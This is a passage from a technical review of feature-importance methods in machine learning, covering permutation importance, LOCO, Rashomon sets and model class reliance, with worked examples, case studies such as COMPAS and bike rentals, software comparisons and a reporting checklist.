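They also used blood proteins to predict the body mass index of 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They narrowed 2,922 proteins down to 50 and trained ten boosted-tree models with different settings. The combined model had an R² of 0.62, while the single models averaged 0.54. Leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite, had a high LOCO score both in the combined model and when the single models' scores were averaged. Two proteins linked to insulin and fat mass stood out only in the combined model, and the error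 bars of their averaged scores largely overlapped zero.

Paillard and colleagues ran a test on data from 572 breast cancer patients, using ten genes that earlier research had linked to the cancer's subtypes and 40 genes whose values they had shuffled across patients to make them uninformative. The combined model identified the ten genes sooner. But shuffling also removes any correlation between the 40 genes and the ten, so the test leaves out useless features that are correlated with useful ones, which are the most deceptive kind.

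Combining the models hardly improves permutation importance. On the simulated problems, the combined models predicted much better, but their permutation scores were barely more accurate than the averaged ones. Unlike LOCO, permutation importance uses the same model for both losses, so much of that model's error cancels. An analyst who uses permutation importance can average the scores over the refits, which the interval requires anyway.

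In *Feature Bagging Provides Stability*, Ma and Sun (2026) prove that training each member of an ensemble on a random subset of features makes the ensemble's predictions change less when a feature is removed from the data, and that smaller subsets give stronger guarantees. Their result concerns predictions rather than importance scores. If predictions barely change when any single feature is missing, every LOCO score must be small, and small scores can be harder to rank.

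### Stable rankings that are wrong

A stable ranking can still be wrong. For example, a program that always ranked features alphabetically would pass every stability check. Repeating permutation importance can reproduce the errors that dependent features cause. Foote and Krizanc found that permutation importance overrated correlated features across ten runs with new data, and Hooker and colleagues found the same across 50 datasets.

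The steadier of two estimates can be less accurate. Paillard and colleagues split the errors of LOCO and SAGE scores into bias and variance. Averaging the scores of separate models sometimes gave the lower variance, but its total error was higher because its bias was larger.

In *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026) use one scale to measure agreement with a reference set of features, whatever its source. The result measures stability if the reference comes from the method's own average scores, and what they call alignment if it comes from domain knowledge or a known truth. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the ratio between the odds that a run reproduces the reference set and the odds before seeing any runs. For a set of three features, they use a prior probability of 1/8, or odds of 1 to 7.

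Suppose 45 of 50 runs select one set of three features and the other five select the set that experts expected. The odds for the most common set are 9 to 1, which gives a weight of evidence of ln(9 × 7) = 4.1, or strong support. The experts' set has odds of 1 to 9 and a weight of ln(7/9) = −0.25, which is slight evidence against it. Conti and colleagues also prove that the weight for the most common set grows without limit as the runs become more alike, whether or not the features they agree on are the right ones.

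Experts can also be wrong, and for most datasets nobody knows the true importance. The analyst can still test the procedure on a case where the important columns are known, by keeping the real feature table, which preserves its correlations, and generating an artificial target from a few chosen columns. If the whole procedure, including the refits, ranks other columns above these, its stability on the real target is no reason to trust it.

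## When equally accurate models rely on different features

Refits show how much scores vary among the models that one training procedure produces. Another procedure may produce a model that predicts just as well from other features. Suppose the target is

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + e,$$

where both features and the noise $e$ have variance 1, and the features have a correlation of 0.99. The best model is $x_1 + x_2$, with a squared error of 1. The models $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ each ignore one feature, and their squared error is 1.02. With 200 test rows, that gap is about as large as its standard error, so an analyst could easily end up with any of the three. But the permutation importance of $x_1$ is 2 in the first model, 7.96 in the second and 0 in the third.

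Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event.

### The range of importance among good models

Fisher and colleagues respond by studying all the good models together. The analyst picks a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, such as all linear regressions, a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ that predicts well, and a margin $\epsilon$. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected loss is within the margin of the reference:

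$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}[\ell(Y, f(X))] \le \mathbb{E}[\ell(Y, f_{\text{ref}}(X))] + \epsilon\}$$

Model class reliance is the range from the smallest to the largest permutation importance of a feature within this set. If the upper end is low, no good model in the class depends much on the feature, and the analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the lower end is high, every good model in the class depends heavily on it.

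The range is easy to work out for a linear model with two features. Take the same equation with a correlation of 0.9. The model $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ has an expected loss of

$$1 + (b_1 - 1)^2 + (b_2 - 1)^2 + 1.8\,(b_1 - 1)(b_2 - 1),$$

and the permutation importance of $x_1$ is

$$2b_1\big(\text{Cov}(Y, X_1) - b_2\,\text{Cov}(X_1, X_2)\big) = 2b_1(1.9 - 0.9b_2).$$

If one coefficient is too high and the other too low, the errors nearly cancel, so a model whose loss is within 10% of the best can have coefficients of about 1.7 and 0.3, in either order, instead of 1 and 1. The table shows the resulting ranges for $x_1$, whose importance in the best model is 2 at both correlations.

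| Margin, as a share of the best loss | Range if the features are independent | Range at a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.80 to 2.20 | 1.24 to 2.94 |
| 5% | 1.55 to 2.45 | 0.55 to 4.35 |
| 10% | 1.37 to 2.63 | 0.21 to 5.59 |
| 19% | 1.13 to 2.87 | 0 to 7.41 |

When the correlation is 0.9, the lower end reaches zero at a margin of 0.19, because the set then includes a model that ignores $x_1$. This margin equals the total Sobol index of $x_1$.

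### Computing the range

A Rashomon set often contains infinitely many models, so the analyst can't score them one by one. Fisher and colleagues instead search the set by solving a series of training problems. Using their ratio form of the importance score, they find the lower end as follows.

1. Choose a weight $\gamma$ and train a model to minimize $\gamma$ times the loss on the original rows plus the loss on the shuffled rows. The second part penalizes models that rely on the feature.
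2. Check whether the trained model's loss on the original rows is within the margin.
3. If it is, lower the weight. If it isn't, raise it.
4. Repeat, halving the range of possible weights each time. The smallest weight that keeps the model within the margin gives the tightest lower bound.

With a positive weight, step 1 is ordinary training on a larger, reweighted table. The upper end is harder to find because the optimization must then favor a high loss on the shuffled rows, and the problem may have many local solutions. For linear regressions with squared error, known methods still find the best solution. Fisher and colleagues rate kernel regressions, which predict from a row's similarity to a set of reference rows, as moderately tractable, and call the computation for neural networks an open problem. An analyst can still search for good models with unusually high or low importance, since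 the true range must be at least as wide as the gap in importance between any two such models.

Some programs instead list every good model. According to *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026), this is possible for rule lists, rule sets and decision trees, but methods for rule-based models scale poorly as the margin or the number of candidate rules grows. For more complex models, analysts can train on bootstrap samples and keep the models that predict well. This usually finds only some of the good models, so the range it gives may be too narrow.

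### What a secret recidivism score could depend on

Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Its formula is secret, but its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, are public. Using data on 3,373 of these defendants, they trained kernel regressions to predict the COMPAS score for violent reoffending from age, race, sex, number of prior offenses and whether the current charge was a felony. They set the margin at 10% of the cross-validated loss and shuffled each group of features together. A ratio of 1 means that a model does not rely on the shuffled features.

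| Features | Reference model | Range among good models | 95% bootstrap interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, priors and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Shuffling race and sex raises the loss of any good model in this class by at most 56%, while shuffling the other three features raises it by at least 77%. Examining only the reference model would not have established either limit.

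To apply these limits to COMPAS, Fisher and colleagues assume that some good model in their class relies on each group of features as much as COMPAS does, either directly or through unmeasured substitutes. Nobody can check this assumption without the COMPAS formula. The upper limit of 3.61 is also the highest value that any model in the class can reach, whatever its accuracy, so COMPAS may rely more on age, priors and the charge than the range indicates. Low reliance on race also doesn't show that the scores are fair because, as Fisher and colleagues point out, prior convictions can act as a proxy for race where police arrest some groups disproportionately often.

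### Importance clouds

Separate ranges don't show how one feature's importance depends on another's. In the worked example with a 10% margin, $x_1$ and $x_2$ both range from 0.21 to 5.59, which could suggest that a good model might ignore both. In *Variable Importance Clouds*, Dong and Rudin (2019) represent each good model as a point whose coordinates are the importances of all its features. The points form a cloud, and plots of two features at a time show the cloud's shape.

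In the example, the cloud runs from about (5.59, 0.21) through (2, 2) to (0.21, 5.59). The downward slope shows that the features can substitute for each other, so a good model can rely little on one as long as it relies on the other. An upward slope would mean that one feature matters only when the other does too.

For linear models with uncorrelated features, Dong and Rudin prove that the cloud is an ellipsoid centered on the best model's scores. Without regularization, its radius for feature $j$ is

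$$2\,|\text{Cov}(X_j, Y)|\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon L^*}{\text{Var}(X_j)}},$$

where $L^*$ is the best loss and $\epsilon$ is the margin as a share of it. The radius grows with the square root of the margin, so a margin ten times as large makes the range about three times as wide. Correlation bends the cloud out of this shape. Ning, Ong and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning*, build a similar cloud from Shapley values.

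### Pooling good models over resampled data

The Rashomon set also depends on the sample. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues, 2023) drew 500 bootstrap samples from one simulated dataset of 124 rows, and the number of good decision trees per sample ranged from ten to more than ten thousand. In one sample, a feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the good trees, which suggests that a tree can be good without using it. In another sample, the same feature's importance ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that every good tree needs it.

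Their remedy, the Rashomon importance distribution, combines the samples:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the rows.
2. Find every model in the class whose loss on that sample is within the margin of the best.
3. Compute the feature's importance in each of these models.
4. For each value $k$, record the share of the models in which the importance is at most $k$.
5. Repeat for $B$ samples and average the shares.

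In symbols, if $\mathcal{R}_b$ is the set of good models for sample $b$ and $\phi_j(f)$ is the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$ on that sample, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{RID}}_j(k) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|\{f \in \mathcal{R}_b : \phi_j(f) \le k\}|}{|\mathcal{R}_b|}.$$

The result is a distribution, from which the analyst can calculate an average, an interval or the probability that the importance is above zero. Every sample has the same weight, however many models it yields. Suppose one sample yields ten good trees, all of which use a feature, and another yields 10,000, half of which use it. The average of the two samples' shares is 75%, although only about half of all the trees use the feature.

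Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems with known equations. It separated the useful features from the useless ones perfectly, but so did four of the other methods, including ordinary permutation importance in random forests. In a harder test, they checked whether an interval computed from one dataset contained a feature's importance to the true equation on 500 new datasets. The new method's intervals did so 95% of the time, while each competing method almost always missed for at least one feature. The new method's intervals also overlapped more across 50 new datasets. On the noisy problems, their median Jaccard similarity was 0.69, compared with less than 0.55 for model class reliance and importance clouds. However, the features in these problems were independent of one another, so the tests provide little evidence about how the method handles close substitutes.

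### The HIV case study

Donnelly and colleagues also searched for genes that help predict how much HIV RNA an infected cell produces. The data covered 74,031 cells from two donors. They took all 7,307 cells with a high level of HIV RNA and an equal number with a low level, then kept the 100 features that individually best separated the two groups. They analyzed sparse decision trees, which have few splits, on 738 bootstrap samples.

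The gene LINC00486 ranked first, with a 78.4% probability that its importance was above zero. No earlier work had linked it to HIV, but it can activate a protein complex that regulates the virus. Three other highlighted genes, PDE4D, HNRNPA2B1 and MALAT1, had known links to HIV, which gives the ranking some support.

Model class reliance would have been inconclusive, because its range for LINC00486 included zero in 96.2% of the samples. This doesn't conflict with the 78.4% from the distribution, because one good tree without the gene extends the range to zero, while the distribution measures the share of good trees that use it. The 78.4% is therefore an average share of good trees, not the probability that the gene affects HIV. It also depends on how trees are counted, since a feature that allows many slightly different splits can appear in many nearly identical trees.

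The number of bootstrap samples is large enough that, with 95% confidence, each estimated probability is within 5 percentage points of the value unlimited resampling would give. This doesn't extend to new patients, because cells from one person resemble each other, and resampling cells can't show how much the results would differ with two other donors.

### Larger model classes and faster searches

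Until recently, these methods were limited to small problems because finding Rashomon sets took too much time and memory. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) approximate the set of good sparse trees with orders of magnitude less of both, and regularly recover almost all of that set.

An analyst may not need the whole Rashomon set. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares importance rankings from the best tree, the best 100 trees and the best 10,000. On a banking dataset, the single tree's ranking had a Kendall correlation of −0.22 with the ranking from 10,000 trees, so the two disagreed on more pairs of features than they agreed on. With 100 trees, the correlation was 0.64 on that dataset and at least 0.7 on 17 others, so a modest set improves on a single tree with little extra computation.

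*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) describes a GPU-based search for logistic regressions and similar models that use few features. In a simulation with 1,000 rows and 1,000 features, the search saved the 1,000 best ten-feature models it found. In some of them, feature 599 appeared in place of its correlated neighbor, feature 600, and the two had similar importance across the saved models. The best model included only one of the two.

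*CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several model classes at once. The paper's program trains models with different settings, predicts which untried settings would come within 5% of the best loss, and uses those predictions to choose which to try next. On COMPAS data, the resulting set included 178 boosted-tree models, 66 neural networks, 33 ordinary decision trees, and models from every other class tried.

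The scores were scaled so that each model's top feature had an importance of 1. For one yes-or-no feature based on prior offenses, most models in a set of sparse trees scored near 0 or near 1, while many in the mixed set scored between 0.25 and 0.6. On two other datasets, no tree-based model predicted well enough to enter the mixed set. A range computed for one class can therefore miss much of the variation, or describe models that an analyst with better alternatives would reject. The mixed set is also incomplete, because it contains only models that the training procedures happen to return.

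### Choosing the margin

Margins of 5% or 10% are conventions, and Ewald and colleagues say they did not study how the margin affects their sets. In the worked example, the range for $x_1$ at a correlation of 0.9 is about three times as wide at a 10% margin as at a 1% margin.

Fisher and colleagues offer a partial answer by linking the Rashomon set to a standard confidence interval. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, a margin of $3.84/(2n)$ gives the 95% profile likelihood interval, under the usual large-sample conditions. In the worked example with 1,000 rows, that is a margin of 0.4% in squared error. If we treat the features' variances and correlation as known, the range is about 1.5 to 2.6. A margin of 10% instead shows what a model might rely on if its users would accept a 10% higher loss. The choice of margin therefore depends on the question, and the analyst can also plot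 the range against the margin, as Fisher and colleagues do.

*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) gives bounds on feature importance that are meant to remain valid when the data lack relevant features, such as income. The method widens the margin within which models count as equally accurate, so that it includes the models that would be right if the missing features were known. It then widens the range of importance values to allow for sampling error and for differences between the groups that those features define. In simulations based on four real datasets, the bounds contained the true importance at least 80% of the time, as intended. However, the simulations used the correct values for these allowances, which an analyst with real data has to guess.

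In the credit data, every near-optimal sparse tree relied on a risk score bought from outside agencies. The best tree misclassified 29% of applicants. When the analysis allowed error rates up to 32%, some models in the set did not rely on the score. This shows only that the data can't rule out replacing the score with other features, which is weaker than Donnelly and colleagues' conclusion that other features could easily replace it.

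### When the range is wide

A wide range of importance scores across equally accurate models can correctly show that the data don't determine which feature a good model needs. You can't see this from a single model's score. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that researchers who ignore the existence of many good models can draw conflicting conclusions from the same data.

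The extra width also gives some protection against a poorly chosen model class. Fisher and colleagues simulated a curved relation and analyzed it with linear models. Their intervals were typically two to four times as wide as ordinary bootstrap intervals. Under moderate curvature, they still contained the true importance at the intended rate, while the ordinary intervals had begun to fall below it. Under stronger curvature, both kinds fell below that rate.

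### Shuffled rows within the set

The most serious objection is that the margin limits a model's loss only on real rows, so a model can enter the set however badly it extrapolates to the impossible rows that shuffling creates. The upper end of the range comes from the model whose loss increases most after shuffling. In the opening example, with a correlation of 0.99 and a margin of 10%, that model has coefficients of about 3.2 and −1.2. Its importance for $x_1$ is 20.8, four times the target's total variance. With exact copies and no limit on the coefficients, the range has no upper bound.

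Fisher and colleagues proposed a version of the range based on conditional importance. In the worked example with a correlation of 0.9 and a 10% margin, the conditional importance of $x_1$ ranges from 0.10 to 0.66 and is 0.38 for the best model.

Cynthia Rudin, who helped develop model class reliance, also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Borgonovo and colleagues that rejects unrestricted shuffling, so at least one leading proponent accepts the objection. Comparing many good models doesn't require unrestricted shuffling. Donnelly and colleagues designed the Rashomon importance distribution to work with almost any importance measure, and they recommend a conditional one for measuring unique information. But their simulations of the distribution's accuracy and their HIV study used unrestricted shuffling, as did the later credit study and the comparison across model classes. Sparse trees keep the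 resulting errors moderate but don't prevent them.

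## Choosing a measure and reporting it, with worked cases

Different importance measures can give conflicting rankings on the same model and dataset. Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners to choose between explanation methods, and according to Ewald and colleagues, most choices were based on superficial criteria, such as the year of publication or whether the results matched their intuition. An analyst who picks the ranking that looks right learns nothing from it, so it is more useful to work out why the measures disagree.

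### Five features with a known answer

The simulation with near-duplicate features by Ewald and colleagues is simple enough to check by hand. The features $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_5$ are independent and standard normal. The feature $x_2$ equals $x_1$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, and $x_4$ equals $x_3$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The target is

$$y = x_4 + x_5 + x_4x_5 + e,$$

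where $e$ also has a standard deviation of 0.1. Taken alone, $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ are all informative. Once the other features are known, $x_5$ adds a lot, $x_4$ adds a little and $x_3$ adds nothing. The features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are useless either way.

Ewald and colleagues used 7,000 of the 10,000 rows to train a random forest and a linear regression that included the products of all pairs of features. Both predicted the remaining rows almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997 for the regression and 0.994 for the forest. The table shows which features each measure flagged.

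| Measure | Linear regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_4$, $x_5$ | $x_4$, $x_5$ |
| Conditional importance | $x_5$ | $x_5$ |
| LOCO | $x_5$ | $x_5$ |
| Leave-in score (one feature alone) | $x_3$, $x_4$, $x_5$ | $x_3$, $x_4$, $x_5$ |
| Conditional SAGE | $x_3$, $x_4$, $x_5$ | $x_3$, $x_4$, $x_5$ |
| Marginal SAGE | Inconclusive, with mostly negative scores | Similar to conditional SAGE |

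The regression's false alarms come from the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$. In real rows the two features differ by about 0.001, so the term changes a prediction by less than a thousandth. Shuffling $x_1$, a useless feature, breaks the match and raises the squared error by 2 × 0.36², or 0.26, which is about 26 times the baseline error of 0.01.

The coefficient of 0.36 arose by chance in this sample. Because $x_1 - x_2$ varies so little, the standard error of its coefficient is about $0.1/(0.001 \times \sqrt{7000})$, or 1.2. Another sample could easily have produced a coefficient of 1.2 and a score of 2.9, not far below the score of 4.04 that $x_4$ gets under a perfect model. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 100 million training rows.

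Because $x_4$ has a near-copy, its ideal LOCO score is only 0.02, compared with 2.01 for $x_5$. Its bar is barely visible on a chart scaled to the top feature. But losing $x_4$ would triple the ideal model's error, from 0.01 to 0.03. A chart of relative scores can therefore hide an increase in error that matters to someone who needs very accurate predictions.

In the regression, the useless $x_1$ and the useful $x_4$ both have a high permutation score and a low conditional one. The analyst can tell them apart by shuffling each feature together with its near-copy. Shuffling $x_1$ and $x_2$ as a pair keeps them nearly equal, so the score falls to about zero. The score for $x_3$ and $x_4$ as a pair stays at about 4.

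### Daily and hourly bike rentals

Real data have no known answer, and an analyst can easily claim too much from them, as the bike-rental data show. The default forest that Ewald and colleagues trained on the daily data had an R² of 0.90 on test rows and a root mean squared error of 623 rentals. Permutation importance and LOCO both placed temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 among the top six features, but in different orders.

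Ewald and colleagues conclude from the LOCO scores that at least weather situation, season, temperature, month, wind speed and weekday are associated with rentals given all the other features. This can't be right for season, month and weekday, because the number of days since the start of 2011 determines the date, which determines all three. A perfect predictor would therefore lose no accuracy if any of the three were left out. A forest loses accuracy because it would need a great many splits to reconstruct the weekday from a running count of days.

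Their own rule for LOCO requires both models to be optimal, and a default forest trained on a few hundred days isn't. The LOCO scores support a narrower claim, that the forest predicted these test days worse when trained without a ready-made weekday column, which is useful to someone building a forecast. The permutation scores show only which columns the trained forest relied on, and they partly reflect its predictions for shuffled rows, such as a January date with midsummer heat.

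In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) used the hourly version of the data. They trained a random forest to predict the logarithm of the number of rentals from 14 features, then ranked the features in two ways: by out-of-bag shuffling, and by shuffling a feature and retraining. Many features ranked similarly both ways, but temperature ranked high under out-of-bag shuffling and low after retraining. Hooker and Mentch warn that an analyst who screened features by the out-of-bag scores might have kept temperature instead of the year, which could harm later analysis.

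The retrained forest probably recovered much of the information about temperature from other columns, such as the season. The gap alone doesn't prove that extrapolation distorted the out-of-bag score, because even a perfect model can rank a replaceable feature higher under shuffling than under retraining. The low rank also doesn't show that cyclists ignore the temperature. To estimate what temperature and its substitutes contribute together, the analyst would have to remove them as a group.

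With retraining, temperature stayed near the top in the daily data but dropped in the hourly data. These results don't contradict each other, because the two analyses used different targets and sets of features. But the sentence "temperature is important for bike rentals" has no definite meaning until the writer names the target, the other features and the measure.

The table lists common disagreements and a check for each.

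| Pattern | Likely explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| High permutation score, conditional score near zero | A close substitute, or terms that cancel | Shuffle or remove the related features together |
| High leave-in score, permutation score near zero | The model uses a substitute instead | Look for related features with high scores |
| Leave-in score near zero, high conditional score | An interaction, or a feature that corrects another one | Train a model on the feature and its likely partner |
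| Positive LOCO score, conditional score near zero | The learner predicts worse with fewer columns, or can't rebuild the feature from the others | Shuffle or redraw the column before retraining |

### From the question to the measure

An analyst can settle most of the choices before computing any score. The following order works for most projects.

1. **Write down the target.** State whether the score should describe a model, a procedure or the world, and whether it concerns what a feature tells alone or what it adds to named other features.
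2. **Skip the model if the question is marginal.** Test the association directly. Ewald and colleagues consider SAGE-type calculations needlessly expensive for this purpose.
3. **Check the accuracy on held-out rows.** If the model barely beats a constant prediction, improve it before scoring any features.
4. **Look for dependence.** Train a small model to predict each feature from the rest. Drop a column that is an exact function of the others, or treat it as part of a group, and group close substitutes too.
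5. **Match the data split to the number and kind of rows.** A large table allows a separate test set, while a table of a few hundred rows calls for repeated refits. If rows come in clusters, such as patients or weeks, hold out whole clusters.
6. **Count the models to train.** With 20 features and 15 refits, permutation importance takes 15 trained models and LOCO takes 315. Conditional importance takes 15 plus the samplers.
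7. **Choose the measure.** For an audit, use permutation importance if the shuffled combinations could occur in practice. To find out what a feature adds, use conditional importance or LOCO. To divide a model's total performance among its features, use SAGE.
8. **Test only what the report will claim.** Choose a test whose null hypothesis matches the question, and correct for the number of features.
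9. **Vary the procedure.** Refit on resampled rows, then repeat the analysis with another type of model that predicts equally well.

Ewald and colleagues say it is unclear whether conditional importance or LOCO works better in practice. Conditional importance is usually easier to get right if the features are roughly normal and the target is hard to predict. LOCO may be safer if the features include many categories with odd gaps and the learner trains quickly. If there is time to run both, agreement between them is reassuring because they fail for different reasons.

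Suppose a bike-rental company wants to know whether to keep paying for weather data. The question is how much the weather columns improve a forecasting procedure that already uses the calendar. The analyst puts temperature, humidity, wind speed and weather situation into one group, since the company would lose them all at once. With 731 days and a fast learner, the analyst can train 30 forests, one with the group and one without it on each of 15 resampled sets. Neighboring days resemble each other, so each test set should consist of whole weeks. The result is the increase in typical error without the weather data, measured in rentals and reported with an interval, which the company can compare with the price of the data.

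### What the software can do

Not every package covers every measure. Burk and colleagues released version 1.2.0 of xplainfi on 24 July 2026. The R package vimp estimates population importance by retraining. Version 2.3.6 is on CRAN, the main archive for R packages (Williamson, 2025, *vimp*), and a data release of 20 October 2026 still covered that version (Balamuta, 2026, *Metrics for vimp version 2.3.6*). Williamson's separate repository has a newer build, 2.3.8 (Williamson, *vimp*). Version 0.2.0 of the Python package fippy is dated 15 March 2026 (PyPI, 2026, *recent updates for fippy*).

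| Software | Measures | Intervals and tests | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| xplainfi (R) | Permutation, conditional and relative importance, LOCO, groups, SAGE | Corrected intervals over refits, tests on row-by-row losses | Works only with models from the mlr3 framework, draws no plots |
| vimp (R) | LOCO-type, leave-in and Shapley scores, all by retraining | Confidence intervals and tests for population importance | No shuffling or redrawing |
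| fippy (Python) | Permutation, conditional and relative importance, LOCO, SAGE | Intervals from the losses on test rows | Slower than xplainfi, built mainly for models already trained |
| scikit-learn (Python) | Permutation importance | Spread across shuffles only | No conditional sampler, and retraining is left to the analyst |

Burk and colleagues' package comparison lists no refitting method for fippy, but PyPI's *fippy* page now includes LOCO. Their remarks on fippy's speed and its focus on trained models may also predate the current version.

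vimp accepts predictions from other software and also handles missing outcomes and measures such as sensitivity. xplainfi offers the corrected intervals for every measure, although researchers have mainly evaluated them for permutation importance. The program's Benjamini–Hochberg correction adjusts the p-values but not the confidence bounds.

The scikit-learn guide shows that a list of "important" features can depend on the metric. In its example, a linear model predicts the progression of diabetes with an R² of 0.356, and a feature is kept if its average importance is more than twice its standard deviation across 30 shuffles. Four features pass when importance is measured with R², but only three pass with percentage error, which excludes sex. The rule isn't a significance test, because the standard deviation reflects only the variation between shuffles.

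The guide suggests grouping correlated features into clusters and keeping one feature from each. This prevents them from masking one another's importance, but the scores then describe a new model, trained only on the kept features. A high score applies to the whole cluster, even though only the feature the analyst happened to keep appears on the chart.

Different packages mostly agree when they perform the same calculation. Burk and colleagues found nearly identical relative permutation scores across packages in their simulated data, except for the R package vip. It ranked the features in the same order but gave different proportions, most likely because it used root mean squared error instead of mean squared error. Someone comparing two published charts should therefore first check whether both use the same loss.

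### A checklist for reporting and judging

A report on feature importance should state:

- the question, and whether it concerns a model, a procedure or the world
- the number of rows, how the analyst split them, and whether the test rows also helped to choose features or settings
- the model's accuracy on held-out rows, next to that of a trivial prediction
- the measure, the loss, the number of shuffles or refits, and the software version
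- which features depend on one another, and how the analyst grouped or redrew them
- the scores of all features in units of the loss, together with the baseline
- what the error bars cover: shuffles, test rows, training rows or seeds
- the null hypothesis of each test and the correction for multiple tests
- the results of at least one other measure or type of model, including any disagreement.

The same list works for judging someone else's analysis. It is best to check the data split, the accuracy and the dependence between features first, because extra shuffles can't fix a mistake in any of them. It is also worth checking the wording, since a permutation score can support saying that the model "relies on" a feature, but saying that the feature "affects" or "drives" the outcome requires evidence beyond the score.

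### The checklist applied to an airport study

Lemay and Bastin (2026), in *Prediction of airport on-time performance*, analyzed 652,781 flights at a major international airport. They built one set of models to forecast delays and another, which they call "inference models", to identify what affects delays. In the inference model for departures, the two most important features were whether the previous flight at the gate was late and how long passengers walk from security to the gate.

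Much of the reporting is good. Lemay and Bastin describe every feature, give results for three types of model and show accuracy separately for late and punctual flights. They also say that permutation importance has no direction. The chosen boosted-tree model had a weighted F1 score of 0.73. This score combines precision, the share of flights assigned to a class that belong there, with recall, the share of flights in a class that are assigned to it. Predicting that every flight will be on time would score about 0.57, so the model learned something, but it identified only 36% of the late departures.

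The data split is weaker. Lemay and Bastin computed the permutation scores on the test set, kept the features with scores above zero, retrained the model and evaluated it on the same test set. With 34,051 test departures and 23 candidate features, this probably makes the test result only slightly optimistic, but they could have avoided the problem by selecting features on their separate validation set. A cutoff of zero is also lenient, since a useless feature can easily score above it by chance. Because they split the flights at random, departures during the same storm can appear in both the training and the test set. Holding out later months would be a fairer test of a model meant to forecast.

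Dependence between features matters most for the surprising result about walking time. Each gate has its own walking time and the inference model has no gate column, so the trees may use walking time to identify gates, and through them airlines and destinations. Shuffling walking time alone also creates impossible flights, such as domestic departures with a walking time found only in the international section. The text doesn't report the number of shuffles, the metric behind the scores, or any conditional or retrained score for comparison.

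Lemay and Bastin say that walking time may be informative without affecting punctuality, suggest that the airport might favor flights at nearby gates, and call for more research. They are less careful about the previous flight at the gate, which they present as an opportunity to improve performance through better gate allocation and faster turnarounds. A late flight can delay the next one, but congestion or a staff shortage can also delay both, and the permutation score would be high in either case.

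To clarify the role of walking time, the analyst could give each gate another gate's walking time, keep that assignment fixed across all flights, and retrain the model. If accuracy hardly changed, the column would have served mainly as a gate label, and the length of the walk would have mattered little.
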